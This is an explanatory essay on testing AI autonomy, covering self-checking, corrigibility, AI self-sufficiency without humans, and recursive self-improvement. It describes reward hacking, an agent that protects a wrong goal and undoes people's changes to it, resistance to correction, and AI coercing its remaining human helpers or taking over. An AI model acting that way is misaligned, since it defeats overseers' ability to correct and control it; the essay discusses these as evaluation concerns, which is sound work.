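A system that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Suppose an agent believes that every fourth year is a leap year. It writes a calendar program and a test that both treat 1900 as a leap year. The program passes the test, although 1900 wasn't a leap year. The agent believes it has completed all four steps of self-correction, but the error remains, and the passing test makes it look more credible.

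A second check helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. If each check independently catches 90% of errors, two checks leave 1% of them. If both checks miss the same errors, 10% remain, however many times the agent checks. At the earlier error rate of 1% per step, two independent checks allow tasks of 6,900 steps, while checks that miss the same errors allow tasks of 690.

Using several copies of a model doesn't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to school maths problems. After two rounds and nine responses, the copies were right 83% of the time. Choosing the most common of nine separate answers was right 88.2% of the time, so the criticism added little. A copy can still help when a model overlooks a mistake it could correct, because the copy is shown the mistake as someone else's, but it can't supply knowledge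 the model lacks.

A different model may catch errors that the agent misses, though models trained on similar data can share some blind spots. Evidence from the world is a better check because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. For example, a real calendar would immediately reveal the leap-year error. For the same reason, a tester should keep a set of hidden checks and count how often work that passes the agent's own tests fails the hidden ones.

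Hidden checks also help when an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for reward hacking in its runs. Metavert reports, in a discussion of cheating, that METR couldn't produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

### Errors in the goal

An agent that makes an error in execution falls short of its goal, but an agent with the wrong goal can succeed and still produce an unwelcome result. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce waiting times, and the agent takes this to mean the time from a patient's arrival to their first contact with staff. It arranges for a nurse to greet everyone at the door, and the measured wait falls to two minutes. The schedule works and the figures are accurate, but patients do not see a doctor any sooner.

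More checks of the same kind wouldn't help the hospital, because each one would compare the result with the wrong goal. The agent would have to compare its goal with what the hospital wanted, perhaps by asking someone or by noticing that patients were still complaining. An agent could be excellent at debugging schedules and still fail to check its goal.

Some errors of this kind are misunderstandings, which an agent trying to do what the hospital wants would be willing to correct. The harder case is an agent whose final goal is a low number on the chart. By the finality argument, it would protect that goal, and it might use its skill at self-correction to undo any change people made to the goal. Better self-correction in execution could then make the agent more effective at pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have.

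### Not needing correction and not accepting it

Full autonomy requires that a system not need correction from people. It doesn't require that the system refuse correction. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it, change its goals or shut it down, without resisting or deceiving them. An agent can have either property without the other, as a surgeon can:

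| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Often needs it | A trainee who stops when a supervisor spots a mistake | A trainee who carries on regardless |
| Rarely needs it | An expert who stops when the patient withdraws consent | An expert who operates anyway |

A low count of human corrections isn't enough to show that a system is competent, because the count can be low both for an expert who makes no mistakes and for a trainee nobody can stop. An agent may also accept advice but be unable to use it well. Greenblatt found that his agents were weak at incorporating advice, but they weren't necessarily resisting it.

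A tester can separate these cases by giving an agent a mix of correct suggestions, wrong suggestions, and instructions to stop. If the agent ignores a correct suggestion, the tester can repeat it more explicitly, with a worked example, to see whether the agent had misunderstood. An agent that silently adopts a wrong suggestion is accepting correction but has poor judgment. A better response is to explain the objection and leave the decision to the person in charge.

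The test should include changes to the agent's goal as well as to its work. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may accept help with a broken schedule, because the help serves that goal, but still resist being given a different goal. Its response to corrections of its work is therefore poor evidence of how it would respond to a correction of its goal.

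## Testing whether AI could keep itself running without people

An agent that catches every mistake in its own work may still need people to keep its computers running. To maintain itself, an AI model would have to maintain those computers and the many industries they depend on.

### What has to keep working

| Layer | What upkeep involves | What the upkeep needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixing bugs, restarting crashed services, closing security holes | Working servers |
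| Servers | Replacing failed drives, chips and cables | Spare parts, and hands to fit them |
| Power | Fuelling and repairing power stations, mending lines | Fuel, transformers, vehicles |
| Buildings | Keeping out heat, water and fire | Pumps, cooling equipment, building materials |
| Chips | Making replacements for chips that fail | Silicon wafers, pure chemicals, chip-making machines |
| Chip-making machines | Adjusting, repairing and eventually rebuilding them | Lenses, lasers and many other specialised parts |
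| Mines | Digging up quartz, copper and other materials | Heavy machinery, fuel, transport |
| Robots | Replacing worn motors, batteries and hands | Every layer above |

Today's agents can do some of the work in the top row, but everything below it needs physical labour. Researchers also test whether a model can copy its own files to another computer, but these tests don't measure whether it could maintain an industrial base.

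A tester could apply the removal test to one layer at a time, by sending the people away and recording how long output continues at its normal level. Spare parts can make a layer look more autonomous than it is. Suppose 5,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips fail each year, and robots can fit replacements from a store of 10,000. The data centre would run at full capacity for two years without people, even if no machine could make a new chip without human help. The tester should record which supplies ran down during the test and whether people would be needed to replenish them.

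### Buterin's AGI and Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In a December 2024 post on X, reproduced by Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin defined AGI as AI that could continue civilisation independently if all humans suddenly disappeared and it were uploaded into a robot body. Buterin admits that this is very difficult to measure, but he thinks it captures what many people feel separates AGI from the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly relies on human input.

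In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term she tries to avoid. She asks whether AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Cotra's definition requires growth as well as maintenance, so AIs that kept a constant number of copies running forever wouldn't qualify. She suggests that AIs might at first make room for more copies by making their code more efficient, but they would eventually need more chips, buildings and power. Over longer periods they would have to find new raw materials and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

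Whether an AI is self-sufficient by Cotra's definition also depends on the world's factories and what people have put AI in charge of, as much as on the AI's abilities. Buterin asks what an AI could do if it had a robot body, whereas Cotra asks what would happen with the robots and factories that exist when the people die. Suppose an AI could run every power station, but people still built and repaired the stations by hand. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build robots to do that work before the grid failed.

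She considers this an advantage in a forecasting target, because she expects companies to automate their own operations as soon as AI can handle them. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay that automation by more than a couple of years in the AI industry. Someone who expects a delay of decades disagrees with her about what will happen, which an argument over the word "AGI" might have hidden.

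The milestone also matters for judging the risk of extinction. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But Cotra warns that AIs might take over the world while still depending on people for physical work, so a lack of self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee safety.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics for Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

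Lee is cautious partly because one of his own forecasts was wrong. Six years earlier he had visited a university where robots made by Starship, basically boxes on wheels, delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects the reasons are a mix of engineering work, repairs and thin profits. Once someone has a prototype robot with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

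### Do robots lack good bodies or good control?

Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because their control software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far behind ours, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile is harder because it requires exactly the right force. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect the training data they would need to match human touch. She also gave the usual reply that other sensors might compensate, much as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because cameras can't do everything an eye does.

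Evidence from factories supports both sides. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) describes a report that the hands of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, break and that its AI can't apply what it has learned to new situations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts factory where 15 humanoids load parts into machines. At first their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily. About 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated adjustments to the grip force and the software, solved the problem, which suggests that control was the main difficulty there. But the openings in those parts were 80 to 120 millimetres across, so the parts were probably much easier to grip than a cable or a small screw.

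When a robot fails a task, a tester can have a skilled person operate it remotely to help determine whether the problem is its body or its software. If the person can replace a server's cables using the robot's hands but the robot's software can't, the body is good enough for that job and the problem is the software. If the person also fails, the body may be at fault, or the remote link may have given the person too little sense of touch.

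### Robots that repair robots

Lee also worries about reliability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether we should extrapolate the trend if production were doubling every year and everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but said repairability is different. A robot isn't worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He compared this with Waymo's self-driving software, which handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, when it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

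Reliability matters even more for self-sufficiency than for profit, because robots would have to do the repairs as well. Let T be the number of hours a robot works between breakdowns, and R the hours of robot labour that each breakdown requires, including making the spare parts. The share of robot labour left for everything else is

useful share = 1 − R ÷ T

If a robot breaks down every 100 working hours and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, 80% of the robots' work is left for mines, power stations and chip factories. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots do nothing but repair one another. The same robots could look fully productive in a company with human mechanics, so a tester should count the hours worked by the mechanics and by the people who make the spare parts.

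Lee thinks AI would need far more than a thousand bodies. He accepts that if a thousand were enough, it could get by with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them.

According to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), Tesla's Optimus robot still has problems with its design, reliability and service life, which Elon Musk hopes to fix by the end of 2027, before Tesla sells it to other companies. Robots also depend on mines, and Musk mentioned limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China.

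### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is hard to write down.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this work before the people leave, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her forecast assumes large gains in general intelligence and simultaneous progress in automating software and physical work.

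Lee's thought experiment is good evidence that AI couldn't take over the chip factories today. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI has worked alongside the experts for years, and Lee accepts that some AI might have the information the others need by then. Cotra's second reply also has a practical limit, because trial and error on a chip-making machine uses up materials and can damage the machine. If no one else can make a replacement, a few bad errors could leave the AI without a working machine.

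A chip company could test how much of this knowledge its AI has. It could record every fault its engineers fix in a month, without recording how they fixed it, then ask the AI for a diagnosis and repair of each one. The faults the AI misses would show where production still depends on what people know. The company should include rare faults from earlier years, since an AI that handles only common ones would eventually meet a fault that stops production.

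### Would anyone pay to replace the last person?

Collier suggested that chip companies have a strong reason to automate their factories. Lee was less sure, because replacing the workers would save thousands of salaries but might not make the factories run much faster. He assumes machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and she expects the shortage to get worse. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he thinks the bottleneck may be expertise, which robots wouldn't necessarily provide.

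There is also less incentive to train specialized robots for work further up the supply chain. AI chips are valuable enough to justify training a robot for one delicate step in making them, but a valve in a mine's drainage pump may not be. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays together from training on a very broad range of text.

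Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation because a mix of people and simple machines is cheaper. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task if a person puts a box of parts next to it. A company that has automated 95% to 99% of a job can hire someone for the rest and expand the whole operation. This seems to be his best argument, because self-sufficiency requires every essential task to work without people, but a company can profit without going that far if its remaining workers are cheap. Cotra's answer depends on general-purpose robots becoming cheaper than those workers, even for odd jobs.

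### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra doesn't think robots are the only path. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. These machines could replace much of today's industrial chain.

Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic also don't heal themselves the way a cut finger does.

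Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology. No such AI exists to test, so this part of both forecasts rests mostly on judgment. For the same reason, slow progress in robotics would make the humanoid route less likely but would provide little evidence about the route through radically new technology.

### How many robots there are and what they do

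If humanoid robots spread quickly, even with clumsy hands, Lee would accept this as an early warning that AI self-sufficiency could come relatively soon. If robotics advances rapidly but companies build few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra agrees that humanoids matter, but she would also count specialised machines that take over more of the chain.

Factories have far more specialised robots than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that five million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% growth a year.

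People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, North America had 204 and Asia had 131, according to the International Federation of Robotics. These averages cover all manufacturing, so they don't show how automated chip factories are.

Humanoids are much rarer, and the counts differ widely. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives the federation's first count, about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the highest of the three figures. Some of the gap exists because the federation leaves out consumer and military robots.

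The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 19,100, and Counterpoint Research (2026) puts them at more than 22,000. But the head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone had shipped over 40,000, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Following one firm's figures over time is safer than comparing counts from different firms. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of 2026 was over 38,000, so production has grown fast.

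In September 2026, Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week. It began making them on a production line in October and aims to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, their total output would pass 100 million in 2036. The number of robots therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, but ten years of doubling is a lot to assume, and the calculation doesn't account for whether the robots can do the work.

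So far, most humanoid robots do little that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehousing and logistics. TechNode's report puts industrial and commercial uses together at over 70%, so the categories are as uncertain as the totals. According to Vedomosti, shops, amusement parks and public transport drove growth in the third quarter, while industrial projects remained mostly experimental. The federation told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed.

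A humanoid robot at the Chinese car-parts factory takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. In about a year the robots handled over 60,000 parts. If each part needed one load, a skilled worker could have done this in about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. The robots' success rate was above 98%, but a 2% failure rate would still mean 1,200 failed loads. City News Service also reports that humanoids aren't expected to do wiring, welding or painting in car factories for at least eight years. Much of the maintenance in a power station or a data centre is closer to wiring than to loading parts.

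### Why 1% of the work could need a million people

Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, in which about a thousand people doing unskilled work sustain a population of AIs. She imagined millions of robots, with people doing the jobs the robots couldn't. Lee thought it would take many more people, perhaps tens of millions, because those jobs are scattered around the world. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

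Suppose the industrial chain behind AI has a million sites, each with enough work for one full-time job. Machines do 99% of the work at each site, and a person has to do the other 1%. The human work adds up to 10,000 full-time jobs. But if nobody can travel between sites, it could take a million people, one for each site.

| Sites that one person can cover | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
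| 10 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

One person could cover 100 sites only if travel took no time and no two sites needed help at once. Better automation might not greatly reduce the number of people needed. If machines did 99.9% of the work, the remaining work would amount to 1,000 full-time jobs, but if people could not travel between sites, the chain would still need a person at every site. An AI population described as "99.9% automated" could therefore depend on a thousand people or on a million.

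The example applies only to physical work, because an AI can make decisions for a distant site over a network. The example also applies to any robots that replace the people. If the robots couldn't travel either, the chain would need a million of them, each idle at least 99% of the time. Tesla could build that many in 50 weeks at its target rate, but someone would have to decide that so many mostly idle robots were worth the cost.

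### Milestones that come earlier

Nobody can run the full test of self-sufficiency, because it would require every human to be gone. Evaluators have to rely on weaker measures, and the most useful are how many people AI still needs and how skilled those people have to be.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee didn't dispute this. She wants someone to map the whole chain, including how much physical work people still do at TSMC and in power production, and then track how the number of people needed shrinks. A fall from a million to a thousand would matter greatly for safety, because an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

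Skill matters because specialists are harder to replace. An AI that depends on 1,000 experts in chip-making machines could stop growing if they refused to work, while one that needs 1,000 people who can carry boxes has billions of possible replacements. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do all their work at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

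| Milestone | What a judge could measure |
|---|---|
| AI replaces specialists' knowledge | Output when newcomers follow the AI's instructions and the specialists stay away |
| A layer runs without people | Months of normal output, and the stocks used up in that time |
| Robots maintain robots | Share of repairs and spare parts that need no human labour |
| Fewer people sustain the whole chain | Number of people needed at all sites, allowing for travel |

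A company could try the test in the first row at one plant. It would give newcomers cameras and earpieces, let the AI direct them for a month, and compare the plant's output with that of a normal month. Specialists could wait nearby in case of danger, as long as the company counted every time they stepped in.

These milestones may not arrive in the order of the table. Cotra expects a period near the end when robots and AI do most of the work and nobody is sure how hard the remaining people would be to replace. Strikes and epidemics would then serve as small removal tests, since they take people away from a site without a planned experiment.

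## Testing whether a system can improve itself

To improve itself rather than just maintain itself, a system has to change something about itself or its successor. A judge should start by asking what it changes.

| What changes | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A model rereads its essay and rewrites a weak paragraph | A better essay, but no better essays in future |
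| The harness | An agent writes itself a better tool for searching files | Better work on later tasks, with the same model |
| The model's weights | An agent trains a model on new examples | A more capable model |
| The method of improvement | An agent finds a better way to choose training examples | Better improvements from then on |

Only a change in the last row can make the process recursive, because each gain then helps produce the next. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that today's research agents make things like training more efficient, but not the research process that produces those gains. A company could train ten successively better models this way without any recursion.

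The rows overlap when the thing being improved also does the improving. If an agent rewrites its harness and then uses the new harness for the next rewrite, a better harness may also be a better method for making improvements, though a tool that helps an agent build websites won't necessarily help it redesign agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could run through a whole research organisation of people and AIs rather than a single program, and that a growing share of work done by AI there doesn't by itself show recursion.

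Even improvements to the method can run out. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run and makes it more efficient. A compiler applied to its own code might become 20% more efficient the first time and another 3% the second time. After a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain.

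### Proving that a rewrite helps

The purest design is the Gödel machine, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It works in four steps:

1. Its designers give it a goal, in the form of a number to maximise, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment.
2. While the machine does its ordinary work, part of its program searches for proofs.
3. The search looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than keeping the present code and searching further.
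4. When the search finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite.

The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from accepting a mediocre change when waiting would probably bring a better one. The rewrite can also replace the part of the program that searches for proofs, so the machine can improve the way it improves itself. It doesn't need a separate proof for each level of improvement, because the proof for a rewrite already covers that rewrite's later effects.

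Proof is a very high standard, though, because some helpful rewrites may have no proof and others may have proofs too long to find. To prove that a new tool would help a language-model agent, the machine would also need axioms for predicting how the model would respond to the tool, and nobody has those. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capability to improve.

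### Growing from a seed

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that improves itself through experience instead of proof. Its designers write only a small "seed" of code and a mission. The system then acts, observes the results, and builds models of its surroundings and of itself. It adds components as it learns and deletes those that perform poorly. It can also inspect and reorganise its own structure, so it should be able to adapt for a long time after it leaves the lab.

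"Bounded" means that the system is limited by its mission, its available resources and its own architecture. It cannot rewrite some parts of its program, notably the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it escape the designers' constraints. The design therefore allows a great deal of self-improvement with only weak autonomy, in that the system can invent subgoals but people set its mission.

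A prototype learned to take part in real-time conversation with people by observing it. Nivel and colleagues describe the accumulation of useful models as recursive self-improvement, but learning one skill shows only that a system has improved, not that it has become better at learning. To establish that, a tester would have to show that the system learned later skills faster than an untrained copy did, even when the earlier skills didn't directly help.

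### Testing rewrites on benchmarks

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses tests where Schmidhuber's design uses proofs. It is a coding agent that edits its own harness, and *Dalek* (2026) summarises the loop:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, taking into account their scores and how many descendants they already have.
2. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
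3. The new agent attempts a set of coding benchmarks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive and may become a parent.

The archive keeps more than the best agent so far, because an agent with a mediocre score may contain an idea that leads to a better agent several edits later.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These are large gains given that the underlying model never changed. But people supplied that model, along with the benchmarks, the computing power and the rule for selecting parents. The result of the removal test therefore depends on when people are removed. The system needed no human help during the run, but it could not have started without those inputs.

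The system also did better than a version whose editing agent stayed fixed, which is some evidence of recursion. However, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that such a comparison shows only that letting the editing agent change helps over a full run. It doesn't show that the later agent would beat the earlier one if both started from the same place.

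Self-improvement can depend heavily on the underlying model, as an earlier system called STOP shows. STOP is a program that improves other programs and is then given its own code to improve. *Dalek* reports that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Post-training refines a model's weights after its initial training, and it normally takes a team of researchers weeks. The agents trained the model for a public logic-puzzle competition with about 4,000 entries.

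People first prepared and checked a base of a starting model, a data pipeline, and code for training and evaluation. In each round, eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of this base. One left its copy unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance, while the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. Another agent summarised the results and looked up the competition scores. A "meta agent" then rewrote the search policy, which guided what the next round's agents tried.

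| Stage | Internal test score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written base | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Round 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth on 1 June 2026. Nobody intervened between writing the base and submitting the final entry.

In round 3 the agents learned to raise the internal score, especially on equation puzzles, but the competition score barely moved. The meta agent responded by asking for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the competition score. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. This self-correction was useful, but in the fixed rules people had already made the competition score authoritative and told the meta agent to use the gap between the two scores.

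The competition score isn't entirely independent either. Shi and colleagues call it held-out, but the system checked it after every round and used it to decide what to try next. Some of the rise from 0.80 to 0.86 could therefore come from fitting the competition's puzzles.

It is harder to say whether the process was recursive. The improved model didn't join the agents that were training it, and every round started again from the human-written base. Only the search policy, which is part of the method of improvement, carried over. Round 4 did beat round 1 from the same base with the same number of agents, but its policy included the best settings from earlier rounds, so it could have scored higher without being any better at finding good settings.

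Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the campaign once, with one base model and one benchmark, and that a base that people had checked in advance limited what the agents could try. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but say this shows only that the loop works at those sizes.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, is much more sceptical. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls it "nonsense" to think that AI will "magically" start producing better and better AIs. He says that evolutionary programs and reinforcement learning have been refining themselves from feedback for decades, but that doing the research that leads to more powerful successors is much harder. He adds that recursive self-improvement requires an AI to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the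 real world.

Bentley is right that a gain of six points on one set of puzzles is much less than inventing a better kind of AI, but his hardware condition seems too strong. People can become better at learning without a new brain, and software could likewise improve its methods on the same chips. Fixed hardware would probably limit how far such improvement could go, without ruling it out.

### The last AI built by humans

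A September 2026 preprint, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, divides the route to recursive self-improvement into five levels. Its researchers come from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the stages in outline, and existing systems offer some evidence for most of them:

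| Level | What the AI does | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed | Strong: decades of evolutionary programs and reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Chooses how to upgrade itself | Moderate: A-Evolve-Training chose its own experiments, though it was upgrading another model |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after release | Weak: the developers of MiniMax 2.7 say it updates its memory and builds skills while running training experiments |
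| 5 | Persistently refines the methods of improving AI | None that is convincing in a deployed system |

The preprint predicts that progress through the levels will differ by field, with a clearer path in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery. This makes sense because software often takes little time or money to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further, proposing as a law that self-improvement can extend only to domains where someone can check the results.

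The preprint gives no timetable and acknowledges several obstacles. Self-improving systems might need enormous amounts of computing power, as well as people to make sure that successive changes bring meaningful gains. Continuing makes little sense if developing and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth. Researchers would also need a reliable way to tell whether a system has become more capable or just better at exploiting tests.

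Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that because the preprint describes a gradual handover, there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. If so, "Who built this model?" will have no single answer, and an evaluator would learn more by asking which decisions people still made.

### A theorem that superintelligence follows

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, presents a theorem that a sufficiently self-improving agent becomes superintelligent in finite time. The scale takes its name from one that ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. It scores an agent from 0 to 1 on up to ten properties, including autonomy, generality, planning and self-revision, and combines them into an index, C. The agent's self-improvement coefficient is

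κ = dC/dR

where R is the total resources used. In other words, κ is the improvement in the index per unit of resources. The theorem concerns an agent at level 3, "Baby AGI", and says that it will reach level 4, "Full AGI", and then level 5, superintelligence, if six assumptions hold:

1. The agent's rate of improvement keeps rising. Formally, dκ̄/dR ≥ a(1 − κ̄)^β for all later R, where κ̄ is κ rescaled to between 0 and 1, a is positive and β is between 0 and 1.
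2. Spending on resources never falls below some minimum.
3. Every score that is below the threshold for the next level rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
4. The agent keeps passing tests of whether it can maintain its performance and add new tools.
5. It keeps producing verified innovations.
6. Wherever its lead over human experts is too small for superintelligence, that lead grows by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.

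The proof depends mainly on assumptions 3 and 6. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 on planning, the threshold for level 4 is 0.9, and the score rises by at least 0.01 per unit of resources. The agent will reach the threshold within 20 units. The proof applies the same arithmetic to every other score and to the agent's lead over people. But the theorem assumes the very thing sceptics doubt, that an agent would keep improving at some minimum rate until it surpassed everyone. Yampolskiy's compiler is a simple example of a system that stops improving.

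Assumption 1 can't hold as written. It implies that the index never rises more slowly than it did at the start, however many resources the agent uses, but the index can't exceed 1. An index of 0.6 that rose by at least 0.01 per unit of resources would reach 1 within 40 units. Chojecki could repair this by requiring the assumption to hold only until the agent reaches level 5. But then this assumption, too, would amount to assuming that the agent doesn't stall before it becomes superintelligent.

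Chojecki presents his assumptions as sufficient conditions, so an agent that failed to meet them wouldn't refute the theorem. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that a real agent would meet them. The paper's remark that superintelligence is "a matter of time" once a good enough baby AGI exists is therefore much stronger than the theorem supports.

### How to check a claim of self-improvement

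Claims about recursion have much weaker support than claims about better products. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving:

| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation of the product beyond the tasks used in development | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing between versions | 60% |
| At least two reruns of the whole loop, with an independent evaluation | 22% |
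| Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start, with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better improver |

A self-improving system has many chances to find weaknesses in a score that people wrote in advance. In one experiment cited by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while the model's accuracy on a hidden measure stayed the same. In another, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

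Selecting the highest-scoring version of a system can produce an apparent gain even if the system isn't exploiting anything. Suppose eight versions of an agent are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the eight scores will be about 1.4 points above that version's true level on average. A judge should therefore retest the winner on new tasks, and should also use a different grader from the one that guided the search.

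The fresh tasks should include different kinds of work, because training may improve only some skills. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports on agents that post-trained four small models. On a competition-level maths test, the models averaged 1.67% before this training and between 0% and 3.33% after it, while the official versions trained by their developers averaged 29.17%. But *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that brought one of the same models close to its official version's coding score of 68.9%. Testing only coding would have made agents seem nearly as good as the developers at training models.

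A judge can test whether gains continue over rounds by giving the same hidden tasks to every version the system keeps. The whole process should also run several times from the beginning, since one good run may be luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a successor has to inherit an improvement and use it, so an agent that writes down a good method but never consults it hasn't improved.

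Rising scores don't show that the improver is getting better. Suppose an early improver raises a system's score from 40 to 50, and a later one raises it from 50 to 57. The smaller gain could mean that the improver has become worse or that the remaining problems are harder. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, which gives both improvers the same starting system and the same budget. If the early improver raises the score from 40 to 50 and the later one raises it from 40 to 56, the later one is better. To show that improvement is compounding, researchers would need a series of these tests in which the advantage grew with each new improver.

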